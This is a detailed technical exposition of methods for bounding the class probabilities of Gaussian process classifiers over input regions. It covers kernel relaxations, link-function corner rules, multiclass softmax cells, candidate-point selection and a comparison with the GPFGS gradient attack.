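The variance is smallest where rᵀSr is largest. The constraints can stay the same, but the problem is now to maximise a convex function. A local solver can stop at a corner of the region where rᵀSr is larger than at neighbouring corners but smaller than at a distant one. It would then underestimate the largest reduction in variance, and the resulting Σ_L could exceed the true minimum.

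A convex function over a bounded region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner, but there can be too many corners to check. If each of 100 kernel values can vary independently between two limits, the region has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 10³⁰. Maximizing a convex function over such regions is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Blaas and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the maximum of rᵀSr, using a method that Rosen and Pardalos published in 1986.

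The method begins by removing the products between different kernel values. Since S is symmetric, it has N perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, u_N with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N. Let ρ_i = u_iᵀr be the component of r along the i-th eigenvector. In these rotated coordinates,

rᵀSr = λ₁ρ₁² + … + λ_Nρ_N².

Each term now involves one variable, so a straight line can bound it once the range of each ρ_i is known. Since ρ_i is a linear function of r and the constraints are also linear, finding its minimum and maximum takes two linear programmes, or 2N for all N components.

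Let l_i and h_i be the smallest and largest values of ρ_i. The square is convex, so its chord lies above it:

λ_iρ_i² ≤ λ_i[(l_i + h_i)ρ_i − l_i h_i].

Adding the N chords gives a linear function that is never below rᵀSr. One more linear programme maximises this function under the original constraints, which makes 2N + 1 programmes in all. Subtracting the maximum from v gives Σ_L.

With two training points, there are five linear programmes. The eigenvectors of S in the example point along r₁ + r₂ and r₂ − r₁, so the rotated variables are

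ρ₁ = (r₁ + r₂)/√2 and ρ₂ = (r₂ − r₁)/√2,

with eigenvalues 0.329 and 0.361. Four programmes, which include the ranges of the kernel values, put ρ₁ between 0.231 and 0.937 and ρ₂ between 0.175 and 0.676. The chords over these ranges are 0.384ρ₁ − 0.071 and 0.307ρ₂ − 0.043. The fifth programme finds that their sum is at most 0.393, so Σ_L = 0.607.

The true minimum is 0.653, and the error has two sources of about equal size. First, the solution to the final programme is r₁ = 0.325 and r₂ = 1, but r₁ has that value only at x = 0.5 and r₂ only at x = 1. Second, the chords overstate the squares there. The chord for component i adds an error of at most λ_i(h_i − l_i)²/4, which shrinks rapidly as the box shrinks.

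On this wide interval, the simple termwise calculation does better than the linear programmes, with a lower bound of 0.619. Both bounds are valid, so a user who computes both can keep the higher one. On the left half, [0.5, 1.5], which contains the true minimum, the linear programmes give 0.623 and the termwise calculation gives 0.620.

Over the whole interval, the constant bounds treat each kernel value and each term of the variance formula separately. The relaxations use the parabola for the mean and the quadratic and linear programmes for the variance.

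| Quantity over [0.5, 2.5] | Constant bounds | Relaxations | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest latent mean | 0.000 | 0.131 | 0.171 |
| Largest latent mean | 0.529 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Smallest latent variance | 0.619 | 0.607 | 0.653 |
| Largest latent variance | 0.974 | 0.964 | 0.964 |

The optimisations also produce the inputs at which the relaxed mean and variance reach their extremes, and the search can use these inputs as candidate points.

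### Kernels that satisfy the conditions

Patanè and colleagues give decompositions for several families of kernels. The table shows the main ones, with constant factors absorbed into the weights θ_j where possible.

| Kernel | Term of φ for coordinate j | ψ(φ) | Shape of ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | θ_j(x_j − x_ij)² | v e^(−φ) | Convex |
| Rational quadratic | θ_j(x_j − x_ij)² | v(1 + φ)^(−α) | Convex |
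| Matérn-3/2 | θ_j(x_j − x_ij)² | v(1 + √φ)e^(−√φ) | Convex |
| Periodic | θ_j sin²(p_j(x_j − x_ij)) | v e^(−φ/2) | Convex |
| Cosine part of a spectral kernel | w_j(x_j − x_ij) | cos φ | Has inflection points |

The rational quadratic kernel falls more slowly with distance than the squared-exponential, and a smaller α makes its tail heavier. Its φ is the same weighted squared distance, so the mean bound again leads to one parabola per coordinate, and only the slopes and intercepts of the lines change.

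#### Matérn kernels

Matérn kernels produce less smooth functions than the squared-exponential kernel does. Each has an order, such as 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2, and lower orders give rougher functions. Patanè and colleagues include all the half-integer orders, for which ψ has an explicit formula, and use the squared distance for φ.

The Matérn-1/2 kernel does not always meet the condition that ψ has a continuous derivative. Its ψ is v e^(−√φ), with derivative −v e^(−√φ)/(2√φ), which becomes infinite as φ approaches zero, so the condition fails whenever the box contains a training point. Matérn kernels of order 3/2 and above avoid this problem because the derivative stays finite at zero distance.

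The bounds remain valid for the Matérn-1/2 kernel. The function e^(−√φ) is continuous and convex, so its chord lies above it and its tangent at the midpoint lies below it, even at φ = 0. However, the published convergence proof does not apply, because one of its steps requires the slope of ψ to be bounded. As the box shrinks, the kernel values at all inputs in it approach one another, so the lines still approach the curve, but more slowly.

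For example, in a one-dimensional box that extends 0.5 on either side of a training point, with φ the squared distance, the tangent is 0.174 below the Matérn-1/2 kernel at the training point. Halving the box roughly halves this error, to 0.088. For the squared-exponential kernel of the two-point example, halving the box reduces the error from 0.0019 to 0.00012, a factor of about 16. A search with the Matérn-1/2 kernel may therefore need to split much further around training points.

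#### Periodic kernels

A periodic kernel gives a high covariance to inputs that are a whole number of periods apart. Its φ contains squared sines, so the sum in the mean bound is no longer a parabola. Patanè and colleagues bound the sum by maximizing each training point's term separately and adding the results. This bound is valid, but it has some of the looseness of constant bounds because the terms may be largest at different inputs. The looseness disappears as the box shrinks, because each term then varies less.

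A tighter calculation uses the fact that all the squared sines for one coordinate have the same frequency, so their weighted sum is a constant plus a single shifted cosine. Over an interval, that cosine is largest either at an endpoint or at a peak inside the interval, so the sum's exact maximum has a closed form.

The variance programmes also need lines that bound each squared sine as a function of x_j. A squared sine has inflection points, so finding these lines may require splitting the interval and merging the pieces, even though ψ is convex.

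#### Sums and products

Users often combine kernels, for example by adding a periodic kernel to a squared-exponential one to model a repeating pattern with a slow trend. If k = k′ + k″, adding the lower lines for k′ and k″ gives a lower bound on k, and adding the upper lines gives an upper bound. Patanè and colleagues then bound the mean for each part separately and add the results. When the lines for both parts lead to parabolas, adding the parabolas before minimising gives a tighter bound, because the separate minima may be at different inputs. The variance programmes need a set of φ variables for each part.

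Products take more work, because multiplying two lines gives a quadratic. The method uses McCormick's inequalities, which bound a product by a linear function of its factors. Suppose k′ lies between k′_L and k′_U over the box, and k″ is at least k″_L. Then

k′k″ ≥ k′_L k″ + k″_L k′ − k′_L k″_L,

k′k″ ≤ k′_U k″ + k″_L k′ − k′_U k″_L.

The lower bound holds because k′ − k′_L and k″ − k″_L are both non-negative, so their product is too, and expanding it gives the inequality. The upper bound follows similarly from the product of k′ − k′_U, which is zero or negative, and k″ − k″_L.

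Suppose k′ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and k″ is between 0.7 and 0.9. At k′ = 0.5 and k″ = 0.8, the inequalities put the product between 0.39 and 0.41, and its true value is 0.40. This step replaces the product with a weighted sum of two kernels, so the method for sums applies. If a factor such as a cosine takes negative values, the weights can be negative, and the upper and lower lines for any term with a negative weight must be swapped.

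These inequalities are not needed for the squared-exponential kernel in several dimensions. That kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, but multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is already a single ψ applied to a sum over coordinates.

#### Spectral kernels

Spectral kernels are sums of products of simpler functions, including cosines. In the stationary case, where the covariance depends only on the difference between two inputs, each component can be a squared-exponential kernel multiplied by a cosine. For the cosine, φ is a weighted sum of the coordinate differences, which is linear in x. The sum in the mean bound is then linear too, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner of the box minimizes it. The cosine has inflection points, so it requires the cutting and merging procedure, and McCormick's inequalities bound its product with the squared-exponential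 factor. Patanè and colleagues also treat a non-stationary version, in which the covariance depends on the inputs' locations as well as their difference.

Spectral kernels can approximate any kernel arbitrarily closely, so the method can in principle handle kernels that have no decomposition. The bounds would then apply to the model with the approximating kernel. To certify the original model, the user would also have to bound how much the approximation changes the latent mean and variance.

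Bounds also exist for some kernels outside this list. Cardelli and colleagues derived them for the ReLU kernel, which describes the limiting behaviour of very wide neural networks with the activation function max(0, z). A kernel with jumps does not satisfy the smoothness conditions, and near a jump the gap between its upper and lower straight-line bounds cannot shrink to zero, however small the box.

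## Turning those bounds into bounds on the class probability

Since the class probability depends on x only through μ(x) and Σ(x), Patanè and colleagues drop x and treat it as a function of two numbers:

Π(μ, Σ) = ∫ σ(f) N(f | μ, Σ) df.

For every x in the box T, the pair (μ(x), Σ(x)) lies in the rectangle [μ_L, μ_U] × [Σ_L, Σ_U]. The smallest value of Π over this rectangle is therefore a lower bound on π_min(T), and the largest is an upper bound on π_max(T). For the probit and logistic links, both extremes occur at corners of the rectangle.

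### The probit link

Under the probit link, Π(μ, Σ) = Φ(g), where g = μ/√(λ⁻² + Σ). Since Φ is increasing, it is enough to find the extremes of g. Its derivatives are

∂g/∂μ = 1/√(λ⁻² + Σ) and ∂g/∂Σ = −μ/[2(λ⁻² + Σ)^(3/2)].

The derivative of g with respect to μ is always positive, so g is smallest at μ_L whatever the variance. The derivative with respect to Σ has the opposite sign to μ, so with the mean fixed at μ_L, a larger variance moves the probability towards one half, lowering g if μ_L is positive and raising it if μ_L is negative. The upper bound follows in the same way from μ_U.

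| Bound | Mean to use | Variance if that mean is positive | Variance if that mean is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on π_min(T) | μ_L | Σ_U | Σ_L |
| Upper bound on π_max(T) | μ_U | Σ_L | Σ_U |

If the mean is zero, the probability is one half and the variance has no effect.

In the two-point example on [0.5, 2.5], the straight-line bound on the mean is μ_L = 0.131 and the quadratic programme gives Σ_U = 0.964, so the lower bound on the class probability is Φ(0.131/√1.964) ≈ 0.537. The upper bound uses μ_U = 0.495 and Σ_L = 0.607, which give Φ(0.495/√1.607) ≈ 0.652.

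| Latent bounds used | Lower bound on π_min(T) | Upper bound on π_max(T) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bounds on each kernel value | 0.500 | 0.661 |
| Relaxations | 0.537 | 0.652 |
| Exact extremes of μ and Σ | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| True probability range | 0.549 | 0.643 |

Neither the constant bounds nor the relaxations prove that the probability stays above 0.54, although the relaxations fall short by only 0.003. The better-placed tangent, which gave μ_L = 0.171, would raise the lower bound to 0.549 and prove the claim without any splitting. The published method keeps the midpoint tangent and removes the remaining slack by splitting the box.

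Choosing the wrong variance can produce a false certificate. By symmetry, the mirror-image box [−2.5, −0.5] has μ_L = −0.495, and its true minimum is 1 − 0.643 = 0.357. The correct rule uses the smallest variance and gives 0.348. Always using the largest variance for a lower bound would give 0.362, which is above the true minimum. Leaving the variance out is also unsafe. On the original box, applying the link function to μ_L alone gives Φ(0.131) ≈ 0.552, but the probability falls to 0.549.

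### Worst cases at different inputs

No tighter bound is possible from the four numbers μ_L, μ_U, Σ_L and Σ_U alone, because the corner that gives the bound belongs to the rectangle. But the box may contain no input with that mean and variance. The pairs (μ(x), Σ(x)) usually fill only part of the rectangle, and if the input has only one coordinate, they trace a curve.

This loosens the bounds very little in the example. The smallest mean and the largest variance both occur at x = 2.5, so exact latent bounds would give the exact minimum. The largest mean occurs near x = 1.2 and the smallest variance near x = 1, and this mismatch adds less than 0.001 to the upper bound.

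The loss can be much larger when the mean and variance rise together. Suppose λ = 1, and μ rises steadily from 1 to 2 and Σ from 0.2 to 3 from one end of a box to the other. The true minimum probability is about 0.817. The corner rule combines the mean at one end with the variance at the other and gives Φ(1/√4) ≈ 0.691, even though all four latent bounds are exact. Halving the box raises this to 0.732, because each half has a narrower range of means and variances.

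### The logistic link

The average of the logistic function over a Gaussian has no closed form, but the signs of its derivatives are enough to find the right corner. Patanè and colleagues write the latent value as f = μ + st, where s = √Σ is the standard deviation and t is a standard normal variable. Then

Π = ∫ σ(μ + st) N(t | 0, 1) dt.

Differentiating inside the integral gives

∂Π/∂μ = ∫ σ′(μ + st) N(t | 0, 1) dt,

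∂Π/∂s = ∫ t σ′(μ + st) N(t | 0, 1) dt.

The logistic function is increasing, so σ′ is positive and Π rises with μ. For the derivative in s, pairing each positive t with −t gives

∂Π/∂s = ∫₀^∞ t [σ′(μ + st) − σ′(μ − st)] N(t | 0, 1) dt.

The slope σ′ is a symmetric bell curve, highest at zero. If μ is positive, μ + st is farther from zero than μ − st for every positive t, so the slope is smaller at μ + st. The bracket is then negative, and Π falls as s grows. If μ is negative, the bracket is positive and Π rises as s grows. The corners are therefore the same as for the probit.

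This argument uses only the shape of the slope, so it holds for any link function whose slope is symmetric about zero and decreases on either side. The arctangent link, 1/2 + arctan(f)/π, is one example.

The user must still compute one integral at the chosen corner, and any numerical error must loosen the bound. A common shortcut replaces the logistic function with the probit that has the same slope at zero, which turns the average into Φ(μ/√(8/π + Σ)). With μ = 0.131 and Σ = 0.964, the shortcut gives 0.5279, while the integral is 0.5272. The shortcut is accurate enough for predictions, but here it is slightly too high to be a lower bound. Numerical integration with a known error limit avoids the problem if the user subtracts that limit from a lower bound or adds it to an upper bound.

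### When the threshold is one half

With two classes and a symmetric link, certifying the predicted class requires no bounds on the variance. A link σ is symmetric if σ(−f) = 1 − σ(f), which Nickisch and Rasmussen note is true of both the logistic and the probit. When μ = 0, the latent Gaussian gives f and −f equal density. Their link values add up to 1, so Π is one half. Since Π increases with μ, it exceeds one half exactly when μ is positive, whatever the variance.

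If μ_L > 0, the classifier predicts class 1 throughout T, and if μ_U < 0, it predicts class 2. In the example, μ_L = 0.131 proves that the classifier predicts class 1 for every input in [0.5, 2.5]. The constant bound gives μ_L = 0, which is just too low to prove this. These tests don't need the variance, so the user can skip the quadratic programme and the 2N + 1 linear programmes used to bound it.

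Methods for minimising a regression model's posterior mean also apply here, because the latent mean has the same form. The method of Tang and colleagues finds the global minimum, using tighter piecewise relaxations for selected kernel terms and formulas that take little compute for the rest.

A certificate at this threshold may also depend less on how the user approximated the posterior. Nickisch and Rasmussen found that four Gaussian approximations had very similar error rates, mainly because all four gave the latent mean the right sign. The predicted probabilities differed much more. However, these results are for individual test inputs, and the worst input in a region may behave differently.

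At any other threshold p, the variance matters. Under the probit link, π(x) > p if and only if

μ(x) > c √(λ⁻² + Σ(x)), where c = Φ⁻¹(p).

For p = 0.5, c is zero, so the variance has no effect. For p = 0.54, c is about 0.100, so the mean must exceed 0.127 if the variance is 0.607 and 0.141 if it is 0.964. The bound μ_L = 0.131 would therefore prove the claim if the variance were 0.607 throughout the box, but not if the variance may be as high as 0.964.

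A lower limit on the probability that is above one half is hardest to meet where the variance is large, so the proof must use the upper variance bound Σ_U. If the limit is below one half, c is negative and the limit is hardest to meet where the variance is small, so the proof must use the lower bound Σ_L.

An easily computed bound on the variance is sometimes enough. The latent variance never exceeds the prior variance, which is 1 in the example. Using 1 instead of 0.964 changes the lower bound on the probability only from 0.5372 to 0.5369, so almost all the remaining slack comes from the mean.

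### Other link functions

Some links are not symmetric. The complementary log-log link, 1 − exp(−e^f), rises slowly from 0 and approaches 1 quickly. With this link, the average still increases with μ, but the effect of the variance no longer depends simply on the sign of μ, and a mean of zero no longer gives a probability of one half.

Blaas and colleagues give a bound for any continuous link that never decreases. They cut the latent line into N intervals, where interval i runs from a_i to b_i. The link is at least σ(a_i) throughout interval i, so

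π_min(T) ≥ Σ_i σ(a_i) × min over x in T of P(a_i ≤ f(x) ≤ b_i).

Here Σ_i denotes a sum over the intervals. For the upper bound on π_max(T), σ(b_i) replaces σ(a_i) and a maximum replaces the minimum.

Bounding each term means bounding the probability that a Gaussian variable falls between fixed limits a and b, given ranges for its mean and variance. For any fixed variance, this probability is largest when the mean is as close to the midpoint (a + b)/2 as its range allows, and smallest when it is as far away as its range allows.

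The effect of the variance depends on whether the mean is inside the interval. If it is, a larger variance only spreads probability out of the interval. If it is outside, a larger variance first brings more probability into the interval and then spreads it beyond the far side. The probability peaks at the variance

Σ_c(μ) = [(μ − a)² − (μ − b)²] / [2 log((μ − a)/(μ − b))].

For example, a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 has probability 0.136 of falling between 1 and 2. The probability rises to 0.161 at a variance of 2.16, then falls to 0.117 at a variance of 9.

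To find the maximum, the user therefore takes the smallest allowed variance if the chosen mean is inside the interval, and the allowed variance closest to Σ_c if it is outside. The minimum is always at Σ_L or Σ_U, so the user computes the probability at both and keeps the smaller. The intervals at the two ends of the line have no midpoint. For the last one, which runs from a to infinity, the probability increases with the mean.

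Blaas and colleagues choose the intervals so that the link function rises by 1/N across each one. Treating it as constant on each interval then adds an error of at most 1/N. For a tolerance ε, they use N = ⌈2/ε⌉ intervals, which keeps this error to at most ε/2 and leaves the other half of the tolerance for the error that shrinks as the box gets smaller. A tolerance of 0.02 requires 100 intervals, and 0.005 requires 400.

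On a large box, this bound is much looser than the corner rule. For the probit example, ten intervals give a lower bound of 0.409, compared with 0.537 from the closed form. Most of the loss comes from minimising each interval's probability separately. The probabilities of the ten intervals must add up to 1 for any one input, but the ten minima add up to only 0.745. The bound stays below 0.49 however many intervals are used. Only a smaller box, with narrower ranges for the mean and variance, brings it close to the true minimum.

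Regrouping the sum before minimising recovers part of the loss. With the intervals numbered from left to right, the link's lowest value on the first interval is zero for the probit, and each later interval raises it by σ(a_i) − σ(a_{i−1}). The sum for a given input equals the sum of these increases, each multiplied by the probability that the latent value is above a_i. Minimising these tail probabilities instead gives 0.471 with the same ten intervals. This version is also valid for any increasing link.

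For the logistic link, the intervals can also be used to bound the integral at a single corner. The values of μ and Σ are fixed there, so there are no separate minima to combine, and the sum with σ(a_i) is a guaranteed lower bound. With 1,000 intervals, this bound is within 0.001 of the integral.

Blaas and colleagues point out that their method extends to posteriors approximated by a mixture of Gaussians. The class probability is then a weighted average of the class probabilities under each Gaussian, so the user can bound each one separately and average the bounds with the same weights.

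### Several classes

With m classes, the m latent values at x have a joint Gaussian distribution with a mean vector μ(x) and an m × m covariance matrix Σ(x). The usual link is the softmax,

σ_i(f) = e^(f_i) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_m)),

which gives the probability of class i.

The latent means alone no longer determine the most probable class. Suppose the latent values of classes A and C are fixed at 0.1 and 0, and class B's has mean 0 and a very large variance. About half the time, B's latent value is far above the others and B has a probability close to 1. The rest of the time it is far below them, and A and C share the probability almost equally. On average, B has a probability of about 0.50 and A about 0.26, although A has the highest latent mean.

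#### The corner rule for the softmax

Patanè and colleagues divide the m-dimensional latent space into boxes, called cells here to distinguish them from boxes of inputs. σ_i increases with its own latent value f_i, where its derivative is σ_i(1 − σ_i), and decreases with any other latent value f_k, where its derivative is −σ_iσ_k. The probability of class i is therefore smallest at the corner of the cell where f_i is lowest and every other latent value is highest, and largest at the opposite corner.

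For three classes and a cell in which every latent value runs from 0 to 1, the softmax for class 1 is between 1/(1 + 2e) ≈ 0.155 and e/(e + 2) ≈ 0.576. If the values run only from 0 to 0.1, the bounds tighten to 0.311 and 0.356.

The lower bound on the class probability is a sum over all cells. Each term is the smallest softmax value in the cell times the smallest probability, over x in T, that the latent vector falls in that cell.

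#### The probability of a cell

The probability that several correlated Gaussian variables all fall in given intervals has no simple formula, so Blaas and colleagues reduce it to one-dimensional problems. For three classes, with intervals I₁, I₂ and I₃,

P(f in cell) = P(f₃ in I₃) × P(f₂ in I₂ | f₃ in I₃) × P(f₁ in I₁ | f₂ in I₂ and f₃ in I₃).

The last two factors are conditioned on ranges. A probability conditioned on a range is a weighted average of the probabilities conditioned on the exact values within it, so it is at least the smallest of them. Once the conditions are exact values, each factor involves a single Gaussian variable.

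Let J be the set of classes from i + 1 to m. Given exact latent values f_J for these classes, f_i has mean and variance

μ_i + Σ_iJ Σ_JJ⁻¹ (f_J − μ_J) and Σ_ii − Σ_iJ Σ_JJ⁻¹ Σ_Ji.

The paper by Blaas and colleagues and the 2021 preprint by Patanè and colleagues both have a minus sign after μ_i in the conditional mean where there should be a plus. If two latent values are positively correlated, learning that one is above its mean should raise the expected value of the other. The formula that Nickisch and Rasmussen use for conditioning on the training values has the correct sign.

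The error matters unless the latent values are uncorrelated. Suppose two of them each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Given that the second equals 1, the first has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36, so its probability of lying between −1 and −0.5 is about 0.014. With the minus sign, the mean becomes −0.8 and the probability rises to 0.32. A calculation using this value could produce a lower bound far above the true probability.

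The conditional means and variances depend on x and on f_J, so they need bounds too. Patanè and colleagues replace every entry of the mean vector and covariance matrix with its range over the box, and every entry of f_J with its range over the cell, then use interval arithmetic to bound the conditional means and variances. The formulas become long because they include a matrix inverse. The rule for a one-dimensional Gaussian then bounds each factor.

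The result is looser than in the two-class case because the method minimises each factor separately, possibly at a different input and with different latent values. If each of three factors is 10% too low, their product is 27% too low.

#### The number of cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of classes, m. The slope of the softmax in any one latent direction is at most 1/4, so limiting its variation within a cell to about ε requires sides of length proportional to ε. Covering the part of the latent space that holds nearly all the probability then takes on the order of 1/ε slices in each of the m directions, or 1/ε^m cells. With 100 slices in each direction, three classes need a million cells and ten classes need 10²⁰.

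The softmax doesn't change when the same number is added to every latent value, so it depends only on the m − 1 differences f_j − f_i, which are also jointly Gaussian. Dividing the space of differences into cells, instead of the space of latent values, reduces the number of cells to the order of 1/ε^(m−1). With two classes, the softmax becomes the logistic function of a single difference, and the corner rule makes the cells unnecessary.

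Training a separate two-class model for each class against all the others also avoids the cells. Blaas and colleagues mention this use of binary classifiers. The probit or logistic bounds then apply to each model, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of classes. If the lower bound for one class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others, that class has the highest score throughout the box. The certificate applies to this set of separate models, whose probabilities need not add up to 1, not to a softmax classifier trained on the same data.

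## Choosing the points at which to evaluate the classifier

The corner rule bounds π_min(T) from below and π_max(T) from above. The search also needs a bound on the other side of each, which is much easier to get. For any input x in T,

π_min(T) ≤ π(x) ≤ π_max(T),

so a single evaluation of the classifier gives both an upper bound on π_min(T) and a lower bound on π_max(T). A candidate point is an input that the user evaluates for this purpose, hoping that it is near the worst case.

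In the two-point example on [0.5, 2.5], the relaxations gave a lower bound of 0.537 on π_min. The class probability at the midpoint, x = 1.5, is 0.632, so π_min lies between 0.537 and 0.632. The probability at the right-hand end, x = 2.5, is 0.549, which lowers the upper bound to 0.549. If the user had asked whether the probability stays above 0.55, evaluating the classifier at x = 2.5 would have settled the question by giving a counterexample, while evaluating it at the midpoint would not.

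A badly chosen candidate point leaves a wider gap between the bounds, so the search may have to split more boxes, but the bounds are still correct. If the claim is true and the user only wants to prove it, the candidate points do not help, because the proof needs a better lower bound.

### The four-point rule

Blaas and colleagues solve four optimisation problems to get μ_L, μ_U, Σ_L and Σ_U, and each solution includes an input in the box. They evaluate the classifier at these four inputs, then use the lowest value as the upper bound on π_min or the highest as the lower bound on π_max. Patanè and colleagues use the same rule.

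The user can find the candidate point for the mean one coordinate at a time. With the squared-exponential kernel, each coordinate has a parabola, and the candidate point takes the value where that parabola is lowest on the coordinate's interval. The parabolas all open the same way, and if they open downwards, the candidate point is a corner of the box. With eleven coordinates, the box has 2,048 corners, but finding the right one takes only eleven comparisons, each between the two ends of an interval.

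For periodic kernels and sums of kernels, bounding the mean may not give a single candidate point, because the bound combines separate optimisations that can end at different inputs. The user can evaluate the classifier at several of these inputs or choose a candidate point in another way.

For the variance, the solution of each programme gives values for the input x, the distances φ and the kernel values r. The user keeps only x. The input for Σ_U comes from the quadratic programme, and the input for Σ_L comes from the last of the 2N + 1 linear programmes.

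The user must then recalculate the kernel values, mean and variance at x, because the values in the relaxation's solution may not correspond to any input. In the example, they give the lower bound of 0.537, which would be wrong as an upper bound on π_min because the true minimum is 0.549.

The four problems in the example give these inputs:

| Problem | Input | Class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest mean | 2.5 | 0.549 |
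| Largest mean | 1.09 | 0.642 |
| Largest variance | Between 2.24 and 2.5 | 0.549 to 0.570 |
| Smallest variance | Between 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.590 to 0.616 |

The variance problems have ranges because the objective of each programme depends only on r, and the constraints allow several values of x with the best r. The solver determines which x the user gets. The rule still keeps 0.549 for π_min, which is exact, and 0.642 for π_max, whose true value is 0.643. After one round of bounding, π_min is known to lie between 0.537 and 0.549, and π_max between 0.642 and 0.652.

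### Why the rule can miss the worst case

Blaas and colleagues justify the rule by saying that the latent mean and variance take their optimal values at these four inputs. This is only approximately true, because the inputs optimise relaxations of the mean and variance. In the example, the true mean is largest at x = 1.20, not 1.09. The true variance is smallest near x = 1, where it is 0.653, but the linear programme gives an input between 0.5 and 0.7, where the variance is between 0.673 and 0.704. The relaxations become more accurate as the box shrinks, so these differences matter less later in the search.

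Even the true extremes of the mean and variance may not include the extreme of π. Suppose λ = 1, and the mean and variance both rise from left to right along a line segment:

| Position | Latent mean | Latent variance | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.676 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.625 |
| Right end | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.691 |

All four extremes are at the ends of the segment, so the rule gives 0.676. The probability is lower in the middle, where the mean is still small and the variance is already large. If the search splits the segment at the middle, that point has the largest variance in the left half, and the rule can select it.

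Neither problem affects soundness, because π_min(T) ≤ π(x) for every x in T, however the user found x. But x has to be in T, so if a solver's rounding error puts a coordinate slightly outside its interval, the user should move it back. With the logistic link, the user also has to loosen the bound by the error limit of the numerical integral, as with the corner rule.

Patanè and colleagues prove that the search ends whichever input is chosen in each box, so that result does not depend on the rule either. The rule is a heuristic for saving time, and neither paper measures how much it saves compared with a simpler choice.

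### Midpoints, corners and local descent

The midpoint is the simplest alternative, but it works poorly when the probability rises or falls steadily across a box, because the extreme is then at an end. On the right-hand quarter of the example, [2, 2.5], the relaxations give a lower bound of 0.546. The mean's candidate point is again x = 2.5, which leaves a gap of 0.003. The midpoint, x = 2.25, has a probability of 0.569 and leaves a gap of 0.023. To get the gap below 0.005 with midpoints alone, the search would need a box narrower than about 0.13 at that end.

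In the example, evaluating every corner would find the minimum but not the maximum of 0.643, which is inside the interval. The two ends have probabilities of 0.590 and 0.549. The number of corners also doubles with each coordinate that varies, so a region in which ten pixels vary has 1,024 corners. The four-point rule can pick a corner without testing the others, and it can also pick an input inside the box.

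Local descent starts from an input and repeatedly moves in a direction that lowers the probability, staying inside the box. For the probit link it is enough to lower g = μ/√(λ⁻² + Σ), whose gradient is

∇g = ∇μ/√(λ⁻² + Σ) − μ∇Σ/[2(λ⁻² + Σ)^(3/2)].

The first term follows the mean and the second follows the variance, so descent can find trade-offs that the four-point rule misses, like the one in the middle of the segment above.

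The starting input matters because descent stops at the first local minimum it reaches. In the example, descent from x = 1.09 moves left and stops at x = 0.5, where the probability is 0.590. The best of the four candidate points for π_min, x = 2.5, is already the true minimum. For π_max, climbing from x = 1.09 raises the probability from 0.642 to 0.643. A search that starts from the best candidate point can't give a worse result than that point, provided the user keeps the best value found.

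When Tang and colleagues minimise the mean of a regression model, they run a local descent in every box using L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient method that keeps each coordinate within its interval. If the best value found in a box is well above the best value found anywhere, they save work by solving that box's lower-bounding problem less precisely.

Their results suggest that finding a good input is often easier than proving a tight bound. They compared their method with three general-purpose solvers on two models trained on experimental data, each with four input variables. On a chemical reaction model with 78 training points, every solver found an input with a value of −1.43, but after up to ten minutes the proved lower bounds ranged from −1.53 to −23.24. On a 3D-printing model with 100 training points, every solver found −1.60, and after up to an hour the lower bounds ranged from −1.70 to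 −24.75. A better input would barely have narrowed the largest gaps. These were regression models, so the latent variance played no part.

Computing the class probability at a candidate point takes N kernel values and a multiplication by the N × N matrix S. This takes little computation compared with solving the variance programmes, so a user can add the midpoint to the four candidate points or run a short descent from the best of them. When the threshold is one half, only the latent mean matters, so the candidate points can come from the two mean problems and any descent can follow the mean alone.

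### Comparison with a gradient attack

An attack on a classifier also looks for a harmful input, so its result can serve as a candidate point. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, adapted a standard attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method, to Gaussian process classifiers. Their version, GPFGS, computes the gradient of the latent mean at the test point x* and changes every coordinate by the same amount ε, according to the sign of the gradient:

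x = x* + ε sign(∇μ(x*)).

This step raises the latent mean, so attacking an input of class 1 requires a minus sign. When ε equals γ, the half-width of the box around x*, the step ends at a corner of the box. GPFGS therefore uses the slope at the centre to choose one corner to test.

In the two-point example, the attack works for some regions and fails for others. At x* = 1.5, the latent mean decreases to the right. With γ = 1, the attack moves to x = 2.5 and finds the true minimum. With γ = 1.6, the region is [−0.1, 3.1] and the attack moves to x = 3.1, where the probability is 0.516, but the left-hand end has a probability of 0.481 and belongs to class 2. The attack misses this change of class however large γ is, because every input to the right of zero belongs to class 1. The four-point rule finds it because the relaxed mean over [−0.1, 3.1] is lowest at x = −0.1.

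Blaas and colleagues compared GPFGS with their bounds at four test points, using the probit link, the Laplace approximation and a tolerance of 0.02. They increased γ gradually and recorded the value at which each method first showed that the predicted class could change.

| Test point | Coordinates that vary | Did GPFGS find a change of class? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic2D | Both | No |
| Spam filter | All 11 features | Yes |
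| MNIST digit 8 | 10 pixels chosen by SIFT | No |
| MNIST digit 3 | 3 pixels with the shortest length-scales | No |

Synthetic2D is a two-dimensional dataset with two round clouds of points, one per class. A short length-scale means that the latent function changes quickly with that pixel. The bounds showed that inputs of the other class existed in all four cases. For both digits, the attack failed even at γ = 1, when the chosen pixels could take any value from black to white.

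GPFGS treats the latent mean as linear, so it fails when the slope points away from the other class, as in the two-point example. Near the chosen spam example, the classifier was almost linear and the slope pointed toward the other class. Patanè and colleagues repeated the comparison with an image of a shirt from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. GPFGS found a change of class in that test but underestimated how far the probability could fall.

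A handful of selected test points cannot show how often the attack fails. Grosse and colleagues had earlier tested it on many inputs and found similar differences between datasets. Their spam filter classified 92.7% of unaltered emails correctly, but only 60.6% after a step of 0.01 and 35.2% after a step of 0.1. Their classifier of 3s and 8s was right on 94.4% of images after a step of 0.2 in every pixel, and on 50.4% after a step of 0.4. Over the same steps, the average size of its latent mean fell from about 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻²⁰, as it would if the images were moving away from the training data. However, a mean of 10⁻⁸ is almost zero, so this classifier gave probabilities very close to one half even for unaltered images and may not be typical.

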